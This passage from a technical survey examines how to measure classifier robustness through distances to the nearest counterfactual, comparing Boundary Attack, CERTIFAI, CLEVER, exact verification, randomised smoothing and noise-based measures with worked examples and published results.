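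Brendel and colleagues compared this attack with three that use gradients, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The next table shows the square roots of the median squared distances they reported, divided by the smallest root in each column, so 1.00 marks the attack with the shortest median distance.

| Search | Digits | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
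|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 4.37 | 2.11 | 2.29 | 3.65 | 4.32 |
| DeepFool | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class, yet the distances it finds on the three ImageNet networks are only 12% to 24% longer than DeepFool's. No search is best on every data set. The Carlini–Wagner attack finds the shortest distances on digits but does poorly on ImageNet, perhaps because Brendel and colleagues kept all its default settings.

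The Boundary Attack is also a useful check for gradient masking. If it finds shorter distances than a search with full access to the network, the gradients are probably misleading.

Its main drawback is the number of predictions it needs. *ADBA* (2024) describes a way to reduce it. Many prediction-only attacks compare directions by using a series of queries to locate the boundary precisely along each one. ADBA instead tests two directions at the same trial distance. If only one changes the prediction, that direction is better. In the three-class example, the boundary is 2 from the origin in the direction of B's nearest point and 1.2 in the direction of C's. At a trial distance of 1.5, only the second direction changes the class, so two queries are enough to prefer it. In tests on six image classifiers, this method raised the share of attacks that succeeded within a limited number of queries.

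### CERTIFAI's genetic algorithm

CERTIFAI also needs only predictions, but it evolves a whole population of candidates. It begins by generating random points that the classifier puts in a different class from the input. Each candidate's fitness is 1/d(x, c), so closer candidates are fitter. The algorithm then repeats the following cycle:

1. Selection keeps the fittest candidates.
2. Mutation changes some feature values arbitrarily, with a probability of 0.2.
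3. Crossover swaps some feature values between candidates, with a probability of 0.5.
4. The algorithm discards candidates that are not in an allowed class and recalculates the fitness of the rest.

After a set number of generations, the fittest candidate becomes the counterfactual. The population size is the square of the number of features, capped at 30,000.

About a year and a half before Sharma and colleagues introduced the CERScore, Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only a model's predictions, to calculate a median squared distance for each of several networks. These included ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which Sharma and colleagues also tested. Brendel and colleagues wanted to compare attacks, not to certify models, but their figure is still a robustness score for each network, so Sharma and colleagues are wrong to call the CERScore "the first ever black-box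 model robustness score". In the abstract of the CERTIFAI paper, they claim more narrowly that it is the first such score to perform comparably to methods with access to a model's internals, but the Boundary Attack had already matched gradient-based attacks fairly closely. CERTIFAI's real advantage is that it works on tables with categorical features and on models such as decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

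The two studies seem to disagree about which network is more robust. Inception-v3 has a higher CERScore than ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 has the higher score under the Boundary Attack. This may be because Brendel and colleagues divide each squared distance by the number of pixel values, and Inception-v3 takes larger images (299 × 299 × 3). If ResNet-50 received images of its usual size (224 × 224 × 3), Inception-v3 is about 8% ahead without the division.

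It is unclear how close a genetic search can get to the boundary with an input of that size. One problem is the number of predictions it needs. On handwritten digits, Sharma and colleagues used 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations, or about 30 million predictions per image. With the same settings, the 5,000 ImageNet images would require 150 billion predictions per network, which would take almost five years at a thousand a second. Their ImageNet search was presumably much smaller, but they do not give its settings.

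The starting population is also a difficulty for ImageNet, because every candidate had to be in the second most likely of 1,000 classes. The network will almost never classify random pixels as, for example, a particular breed of dog, so the search must have started in some other way.

Even with a good start, mutation is a poor way to refine an image. In the Boundary Attack's results for Inception-v3, a typical pixel value differs from the original by only about 0.00025, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a mutation draws a new value at random from the full range, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing that close to the original. On average, the new value is at least 0.25 away, which is more than the total ℓ2 length of the Boundary Attack's median change, about 0.13. Crossover can only rearrange values that the population already contains.

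The published scores suggest that the search stopped far from the nearest counterfactuals. Weng and colleagues' white-box attacks on Inception-v3 reached the second most likely class at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.287. This is a mean squared change of about 0.0000003 over the image's 268,203 values. With the standard SSIM constants, a change of that size can lower SSIM by at most about 0.003, so 1/SSIM would be at most about 1.003. The CERScore for the same network and kind of target is 1.17. The two tests used different images, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either CERTIFAI's counterfactuals were usually much too far away, or the search failed badly on a few images that dominate the average.

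The CERScore for ImageNet networks therefore probably measures how hard it is for this search to find close counterfactuals, more than how far the inputs are from the boundary. The results for digit images are more encouraging, since the counterfactuals look almost identical to the originals. For tables with few features, a genetic search is a reasonable choice, provided someone repeats it with a larger population to see whether the distances shrink.

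### Testing the searches themselves

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones. *AttackBench* (2024) argues that these comparisons are often unfair because they use different models, settings and amounts of computation. It gives every gradient-based attack the same maximum number of queries and measures how close each comes to the best known result. It also reports faults in published code that stop many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. Two auditors who use the same attack from different libraries may therefore get different average distances.

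AttackBench's optimality index starts from the shortest distance that any attack in its pool finds for each image. These distances define the attack frontier, the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce. The index for a single attack is

(a · M − area under the attack's curve) / (a · M − area under the frontier),

where a is the accuracy on unaltered images and M is the largest distance on the frontier. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the frontier everywhere.

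A score can be near 100% despite sizeable errors. In the running example, the true distances are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, with an average of 1.6. If all three predictions are correct and an attack finds distances of 2, 1.6 and 2, its average is 1.87 and it scores (2 − 1.87)/(2 − 1.6) = 33%. If we add a very robust fourth input, at distance 10, and the attack measures it correctly, the averages become 3.7 for the frontier and 3.9 for the attack. The score rises to (10 − 3.9)/(10 − 3.7) = 97%, although the attack still overstates the distance of the first input by two thirds.

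Scionis and colleagues build on this index. Because different attacks do best on different images, they combine several and keep the shortest distance for each image. To build a combination, they start with no attacks and repeatedly add the option that most improves the average index per extra query. The options include more steps for an attack, a new random start, or a run aimed at a particular wrong class. They chose the combinations using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others.

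Random starts turned out to be worth a large share of the budget. In the 12,000-query ensemble for ℓ1, they take up 9,300 queries.

The next table shows on how many of the 13 test classifiers the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality index.

| Norm | 4,000 queries per image | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, since Scionis and colleagues chose them to maximise this index, while AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, they ran it at ten budgets and connected the results with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below those lines, they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

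The result is closer at the standard budgets AutoAttack was designed for. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat it in 28 of 39 combinations of classifier and norm: all 13 under ℓ2, ten under ℓ1, but only five under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Some ℓ2 differences are large. For one ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. The ensembles are therefore the better choice for measuring average ℓ2 distances, while AutoAttack remains at least as good for checking a single ℓ∞ budget.

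An important weakness of the ensembles is that all their attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks can't faithfully test defences that hide gradients. AutoAttack includes one attack, Square, that doesn't need gradients. Adding the Boundary Attack or a similar method to the ensembles would give them some protection too, because the ensembles only need a distance for each image.

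Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, they consider the comparison settled, because more queries can only lower the new curve. The new classifier therefore cannot overtake the established one's current estimate. But that estimate is also an upper limit, which a better attack might lower. Proving that the established classifier is more robust would require showing that it has no counterfactuals within a given distance.

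## How can one show that no nearer counterfactual exists?

Failing to find a closer counterfactual doesn't prove that there isn't one. A proof has to cover every point within some radius of the input at once. That radius is a lower bound on Δ(x), and together with the best attack it brackets the true distance:

proved radius ≤ Δ(x) ≤ shortest distance found.

In the earlier example with a circular boundary, DeepFool moved the input (1, 0) by 1.5 to reach the other class. If someone also proves that no counterfactual lies within 0.82, the distance to the nearest one is between 0.82 and 1.5, a range too wide for most comparisons. Bisecting DeepFool's path lowers the upper bound to 1.00, so no future attack can reduce the measured distance by more than 18%.

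A classifier's average distance to counterfactuals likewise lies between its average proved radius and its average attack distance. If these bounds are 0.9 and 1.5 for one classifier and 1.1 and 1.3 for another, they don't determine which average distance is larger. The order is certain only when one classifier's average proved radius exceeds the other's average attack distance.

### A bound from the steepness of the scores

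A score gap alone doesn't give a distance, but it does give a lower bound if one knows how fast the gap can close. Let g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) be the predicted class's lead over a rival j. Suppose that moving the input by r never changes this lead by more than L‖r‖. (L is called a Lipschitz constant.) Then

g(x + r) ≥ g(x) − L‖r‖,

which stays positive as long as ‖r‖ < g(x)/L. The boundary with class j is therefore at least g(x)/L away, and Δ(x) is at least the smallest of these values over all rivals. For a linear classifier, L is the length of the weight difference, and the bound equals the exact distance.

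For a smooth function, L is the maximum length of the gradient. This maximum can be taken over just the points within some radius R of the input, but the bound then can't exceed R, because the function might be steeper farther away. In the circle example, the lead at the input (1, 0) is 3, and the gradient's length is twice the distance from the origin, so it is at most 2(1 + R) within R of the input.

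| R | L | Lead / L | Proved radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.82 | 3.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A large R makes the bound loose because it includes steep places that have nothing to do with the nearest boundary.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tightens the bound for networks with smooth units by including curvature. If b is the gradient's length at x and a is the greatest curvature nearby, the lead is at least g(x) − b‖r‖ − ½a‖r‖². In the circle example this bound is 3 − 2‖r‖ − ‖r‖², which reaches zero when ‖r‖ = 1, the true distance.

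A useful L is hard to find for a neural network. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input gives a valid L, but it is usually too large for the bound to be useful.

### CLEVER estimates the steepness

CLEVER, the score that Sharma and colleagues used as a benchmark for the CERScore, estimates L from a sample. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the procedure for one image and one target class:

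1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient of the lead at each point, and keep the greatest length.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory allows only three families of distribution for the maximum of many random draws, and this one has a finite upper end.
4. Take that upper end as L, and report the lead divided by L, or 5 if that is smaller.

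The upper end of the fitted distribution can lie above every sampled gradient, so the method partly allows for steeper places that it missed. The distribution also fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but a good fit is little evidence about steep regions too small or unusual to appear in a sample.

The choice of ball makes this worse. In the 150,528 dimensions of a typical ImageNet input, practically all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. If the samples are uniform in the ball of radius 5, practically every one is about 5 away from the image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the class at average distances below 0.9. The sample therefore contains almost none of the gradients that matter most, those between the image and its nearest boundary.

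A CLEVER score is too high if an attack succeeds at a shorter distance. On Inception-v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack did so for 15% of images when it targeted the second most likely class and for 25% when it targeted the least likely one. The excess was usually small, and the share never exceeded 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. A stronger attack might reveal more errors. These errors also slightly weaken CERTIFAI's comparison, because CLEVER scores are most often too high for Inception-v3, the network they rank first.

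### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that CLEVER shares the main weakness of attacks. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels, which barely changes the predictions. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

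Strictly, this example breaks CLEVER's assumptions, because a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which gives the function a true L and a valid but tiny bound. If each ramp takes up one ten-billionth of its step, all 512,000 samples from a 784-pixel image together have only about a 4% chance of hitting any ramp, so CLEVER would still almost certainly report its maximum of 5.

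He adds that numerical rounding can have a similar effect by accident, for example when a saturated unit's gradient rounds to zero. The user then gets a good score and no warning. He points out that the score only estimates a bound and doesn't establish one.

Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. It uses logits instead of the final probabilities, which can saturate, and it samples many points, so some will often fall outside a small flat region. To handle the staircase, they run the input through it as usual but leave it out when they compute the gradient.

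They tested this on a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet images, with two input transformations that hide gradients. For the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with each colour reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. So neither transformation produced a falsely high score.

This answers the staircase example for someone who knows the staircase is there, and Goodfellow had already conceded that such a user might get reasonable estimates. It doesn't help an outside auditor who can't see the model, or a designer who hasn't noticed the masking, and the estimate still doesn't prove that no nearer counterfactual exists.

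### Exact verification

In principle, one can find Δ(x) exactly for a ReLU network. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a linear programme can find the nearest counterfactual under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which can reach 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, for a network with 72 undecided units.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y must satisfy

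y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A solver then minimises the distance subject to these conditions and the requirement that another class scores at least as high. It rules out whole groups of combinations at a time.

Faster, incomplete verifiers let a take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose l = −2, u = 3 and z = −1. The real unit outputs 0, but the relaxed conditions allow any output from 0 to 0.6. If the relaxed network has no counterfactual within some radius, neither does the real one. If the relaxed network does have one, it may not exist in the real network, so the verifier can't determine whether the real network has a counterfactual within that radius.

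Larger networks are sometimes manageable because a unit that is always on or always off near the input needs no variable. On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues' method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 58 seconds when they computed the units' ranges over all possible images instead of just nearby ones. The method handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, and found that 4.38% did and the rest provably did not.

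### How far off are the attacks?

Exact verification can also test whether an attack has found the nearest counterfactual. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from the distance found by a Carlini–Wagner attack. They used Reluplex, an exact solver, to check whether a counterfactual existed within half that distance, and kept halving the remaining interval until it was narrower than 0.001.

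Their network for handwritten digits was tiny, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest counterfactual in each of the nine other digit classes, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. The table covers only the searches that finished.

| Training | Norm | Finished | Attack's average distance | True average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
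| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Under ℓ∞, the minimal changes for both networks were on average about 12% smaller than those the attack found, and an error of the same proportion doesn't alter a ranking. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. When the attack did badly on an image with one target, it also tended to do badly with the others, because the gradient initially led away from the nearest point. Random steps before the attack didn't help much here, although some of the 2026 ensembles use most of their queries on random starts.

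Comparing the two networks gives rare proof that adversarial training can work. In the 35 searches that finished for both, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This is an increase of 323%, and the 423% improvement that Carlini and colleagues report is actually the ratio of the two distances. In seven of the 35 cases the distance shrank, by 12.8% on average.

The factor of 4.2 may be too high for typical inputs. The searches that finished on the ordinary network were mostly those with short distances. The attack found an average distance of 0.042 on these inputs, compared with 0.063 on all 90. Over all 90 searches, the shortest distances found average 0.061 on the ordinary network and 0.203 on the other, a ratio of 3.3, though many of these distances aren't proved to be minimal.

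### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verification tools now compete every year on standard problems. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. These are some of the image classifiers in the 2026 competition:

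| Network | Images | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| Two ResNets | CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 |
| ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 18 |

Verifiers attempt networks of these sizes but can run out of time, in which case they score nothing for the problem. A high parameter count also doesn't always make a problem hard. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which is far easier to check than a change to all 150,528 values. The transformers' designers kept them small to make verification feasible, and the models classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The VGG-16 problems, which are at the top of the size range, date back to 2022.

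Each robustness problem in the competition covers one fixed budget. Finding Δ(x) requires solving a series of these problems with different budgets, and finding an average distance requires a series for every input. If some of the problems time out, the result should be reported as an interval.

Even a complete proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers treat its arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round. A point very close to the boundary can therefore change class depending on the software. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one.

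### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing copes with larger networks by changing the classifier. The new, smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and runs the original classifier on each copy. It predicts the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

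R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this certified radius to Cohen and colleagues, who published it in 2019.

The formula gives the exact distance when the boundary is straight. In the running example with only classes A and B, the input is at the origin, 2 from the boundary. With σ = 1, the noise moves it across the boundary with a probability of 2.3%, the chance of a shift of more than two standard deviations in that direction. So p_A is 97.7% and R is 2. For a given p_A, no boundary can be nearer than a straight one, so the true distance is at least R whatever the boundary's shape.

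p_A has to be estimated from samples. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier gives the same answer for 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.897, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63.

A second version of the formula also uses the runner-up's probability, p_B:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This can certify a prediction even when p_A is below one half. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20, the radius is 0.18, while the simpler formula certifies no radius.

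The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original may still change its answer after a tiny change to x, even if its answers on noisy copies of x mostly stay the same. A company therefore has the guarantee only if it deploys the smoothed classifier, which requires running the network many times for every prediction.

### Is the average certified radius a good score?

Researchers often rank smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius (ACR), counting misclassified inputs as zero. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, ACR is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's average distance to the nearest counterfactual. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using ACR.

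They first prove that the ACR, like the average distance, can be arbitrarily large for a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Noise never changes its answer, so its radius is limited only by the number of noisy copies. They compare it with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 on every input and is always right, using two equally common classes and σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant answer | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
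|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. With the usual 100,000 copies, the same formula gives about 1.9 for the classifier that always gives the same answer and 1.3 for the useful one.

The trouble comes from Φ⁻¹, which gets steeper as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.49 on a hard input adds nothing to the ACR, and raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about as much as raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input.

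To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues tried to raise the ACR by concentrating on easy images. Partway through training, they discarded the images with low p_A. They then showed the network the easiest remaining images more often and searched for noise that would still make it misclassify them. The table below compares their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5 with those of plain training on noisy images and CAT-RS, the best earlier method by ACR. The last four columns give the percentage of test images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the value in the column heading.

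| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 |

Their method has the highest ACR and the lowest accuracy. It also beat the earlier methods at the other two noise levels on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reproduced 85% to 97% of the earlier methods' gain over plain noise training. Its lead over CAT-RS in the table is only 0.003, but even a tie would show that ignoring hard images raises ACR about as much as years of work on better training.

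The earlier gains are still real. CAT-RS certifies far more images at a radius of 1.0 than plain noise training does, and Sun and colleagues accept that this is progress. Their argument is strongest against using the ACR alone to choose the best method, as seven of the 13 papers they surveyed did.

They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each one. Among their own networks, the one with σ = 1.0 has a higher ACR than the one with σ = 0.25 (0.844 against 0.564), but it certifies fewer images at a radius of 0.25 (39.4% against 69.1%). When the number of noisy copies varies between studies, they suggest publishing the distribution of p_A instead. If one classifier has a larger share of inputs than another above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it is better however many copies the tester uses.

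## Does the distance predict errors under ordinary noise?

An attacker searches for the shortest path to the decision boundary, but sensor noise usually moves an input in some other direction. Whether a large average distance also protects against noise depends on the shape of the boundary and the kind of noise. For Gaussian noise on photographs, the average distance predicts the error rate well. Distance is a less reliable predictor of errors on individual inputs, and it can fail to predict errors caused by changes such as fog or a loss of contrast.

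### The shortest path and a random one

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies Δ away from the input, and the noise n adds an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ to each of d features. Only movement at right angles to the boundary matters. If u is the vector of length 1 in that direction, the noise moves the input towards the boundary by

u · n = u₁n₁ + … + u_d n_d.

This sum is Gaussian with variance σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = σ², however many features there are. The prediction changes when the sum exceeds Δ, so

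P(change) = Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. This is the certified-radius formula from randomised smoothing, solved for the probability instead of the distance.

The total length of the noise, in contrast, is about σ√d, so it grows with the number of features d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so with Δ = σ = 0.25 the noise has a length of about 13.9, or about 55 times Δ. Yet it changes the prediction only Φ(−1) ≈ 16% of the time, because almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary.

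With several rival classes, noise can cross any of their boundaries. In the running example, the origin is 1.2 from class C and 2 from class B. With σ = 1, noise crosses the boundary with C 11.5% of the time and the boundary with B 2.3% of the time, so the prediction changes at least 11.5% and at most 13.8% of the time.

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this result for linear classifiers. They define robustness to random noise as the greatest length at which a random change alters the prediction with probability at most a small q, averaged over inputs. This length is between √d/√(2 ln(2/q)) and √d/√(1 − 12q) times the average distance to the boundary. For q = 1%, the factors are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The Gaussian formula gives a more precise factor of √d/2.33 = 0.43√d, since Φ(−2.33) is 1%.

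Their measurements match this value closely. The table covers their SVMs with straight, quadratic and cubic boundaries, on handwritten digits (4s against 5s) and the photographs of aeroplanes and cars. All images have length 1.

| Task | Boundary | Average distance | Noise length for 1% changes | Ratio | Flat-boundary ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Straight | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
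| Digits | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Digits | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Photographs | Straight | 0.04 | 0.94 | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| Photographs | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24.3 | 23.8 |
| Photographs | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22.3 | 23.8 |

The distances have only one or two significant digits, so the near-perfect agreement for photographs is partly luck. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure noise robustness for their most flexible SVMs. Such a classifier may confine one class to small pockets of the input space. An input in the other class can then be close to a pocket even though random noise of any length almost never moves it into that pocket.

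Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result in two ways. They first considered an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the boundary is flat, this attacker needs a change of about √(d/m) times Δ, which is only about ten times Δ when m is 1% of d. GoogLeNet's average distance was 0.19% of an image's length, so the attacker would need a change of about 1.9%.

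They also proved that the square-root rule still holds if the boundary curves gently enough. For purely random noise, a ball of radius at least 5dΔ must fit against every point of the boundary, on both sides. With 3,072 features and Δ = 0.25, that radius is at least 3,840, whereas no two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart. They report that the rule describes real deep networks very accurately, but their proof can't explain why, because its condition is so strict.

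### Three reasons the nearest counterfactual may mislead

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to the nearest counterfactual is not a valid measure of robustness to accidental changes. They single out CERTIFAI's score, which Sharma and colleagues present as a general measure of robustness. Scher and Trügler instead propose measuring the probability that a prediction stays the same under the noise expected for that input, which they call real-world robustness.

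Their first reason is that boundaries have different shapes. They analyse a rule that assigns an input to one class if both of its features exceed a threshold, which gives a boundary with a right-angled corner. Suppose σ = 1, and consider three inputs that are all 1 away from this boundary:

- Noise changes the prediction 16% of the time for an input that is near one edge and far from the other.
- It does so 29% of the time for an input inside the corner, at a distance of 1 from both edges.
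- It does so only 6% of the time for an input outside the corner, diagonally opposite its tip.

In high dimensions, even a slight curve can matter. If H is the average curvature of the boundary around its nearest point, counted as positive where the boundary bends around the input, then noise acts roughly as if the boundary were flat and at a distance of

Δ − ½σ²(d − 1)H.

With 3,072 features, noise of σ = 0.1 and a minimal distance of Δ = 0.2, noise changes the prediction 2.3% of the time if the boundary is flat. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 100, which would look flat in any picture, the rate is 32% for an input inside the sphere and 0.02% for one outside. The rates differ even though the minimal distance is the same, because noise moves the input a little in thousands of directions at once and the boundary's slight curvature in each direction adds up.

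The second reason is that noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose one sensor has a noise level of 0.5 and another has 2, and two inputs are each 1 from a flat boundary. Noise changes the prediction 2.3% of the time if only the first sensor's reading can take the input across the boundary, and 31% of the time if only the second's can. Dividing each feature by its noise level before measuring distance would solve this if the noise is independent and the boundary is flat. Scher and Trügler accept that a better distance function would help in part, but it can't correct for the boundary's shape. The noise may also vary from input to input, as with a thermometer that is less accurate at high temperatures.

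The third reason is saturation. Once an input is far from the boundary, moving it further away hardly makes it more robust to noise. With σ = 1, increasing Δ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of a change from 16% to 2.3%, while increasing Δ from 5 to 10 lowers it by less than one in a million.

If the boundary is flat and every input has the same noise, saturation does not change which inputs are more robust, because Φ(−Δ/σ) always falls as Δ grows. But saturation does affect averages, so which model is more robust on average can depend on how strong the noise is. Model P has every input 1.0 from the boundary, while model Q has half its inputs at 0.1 and half at 2.5, which gives Q the larger average distance. If the boundaries are flat and σ = 0.5, noise changes 2.3% of P's predictions and 21% of Q's. If σ = 2, it changes 31% of P's and 29% of Q's.

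### Flowers, radar and fog

Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three data sets. For the first two, they drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test input and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Repeating the procedure 20 times gave almost identical results, with correlations above 0.999 between runs.

The first test used two of the three species in the Iris data and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The second used the Ionosphere data, with 32 numerical features, and a neural network. In both tests, distance and robustness ranked some inputs differently. The correlation between them depended on the assumed noise strength and peaked at a scale set by the classifier. A peak makes sense because very weak noise leaves nearly every input with a robustness close to 1, and very strong noise makes an input's starting position almost irrelevant. Scher and Trügler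 point out that the noise in a real application is unlikely to match the scale at which the distance works best.

They then replaced the uniform noise with noise that had a random covariance matrix, so that it was stronger in some directions and correlated between features. This changed the robustness values noticeably on Iris but hardly at all on Ionosphere, probably because Ionosphere has more features. When the matrices are generated their way, the variance along any given direction typically differs from its average by about 58% with Iris's four features, but by only 25% with 32 features.

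Some of the disagreement in the rankings may come from the searches for counterfactuals. Scher and Trügler's argument assumes perfect counterfactuals, but their experiments used approximate methods, which can overstate an input's distance and misrank it even if the true distances would predict noise errors well. They note that imperfect counterfactuals are an even worse guide to errors under noise. That is a fair criticism of the scores people compute, but the use of approximate methods makes these tests weaker evidence against the minimal distance itself.

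The third test is more realistic. A small neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative estimates for each hour, and Scher and Trügler used the spread of these estimates to model the noise separately for each prediction. (Ten estimates can vary in at most nine independent directions, so this model assumes no noise in at least one direction.) They measured the distance to the boundary with DeepFool.

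Many predictions had a robustness of nearly 1, and none fell below 0.5. The lower limit is what one would expect if the fog classifier's boundary is roughly flat on the scale of the noise, because symmetric noise centred on an input can't carry it across a flat boundary more than half the time. Scher and Trügler, however, say that nobody could have deduced these results from the distances. A forecaster can't tell from the distance alone how likely a particular prediction is to change, because that also depends on the noise at that hour.

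Samples don't have to cover the input space to estimate a probability. With 10,000 copies, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whether there are four features or 3,072. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic when they call their sampling method unsuitable for inputs with many features because of poor coverage. Describing the noise is harder, since a full covariance matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million separate entries.

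### Evidence that the two go together

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified point with PGD, a standard gradient attack. If the boundary is flat, that point should be 2.33σ from the image.

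Most results lay close to this prediction, including those for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with larger distances than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from the error rates in noise. For instance, if the boundary is flat, a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 implies that the nearest error is only 0.23 from the image, although the noisy copies are about 5.54 from it.

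A boundary with a radius of 100 could make the formula fail, so this agreement suggests that the boundary's bends in thousands of directions are extremely slight or largely cancel out. Each point in the comparison is the median of 50 images, and the search stopped at a distance of 1, so the result describes groups of images better than individual ones.

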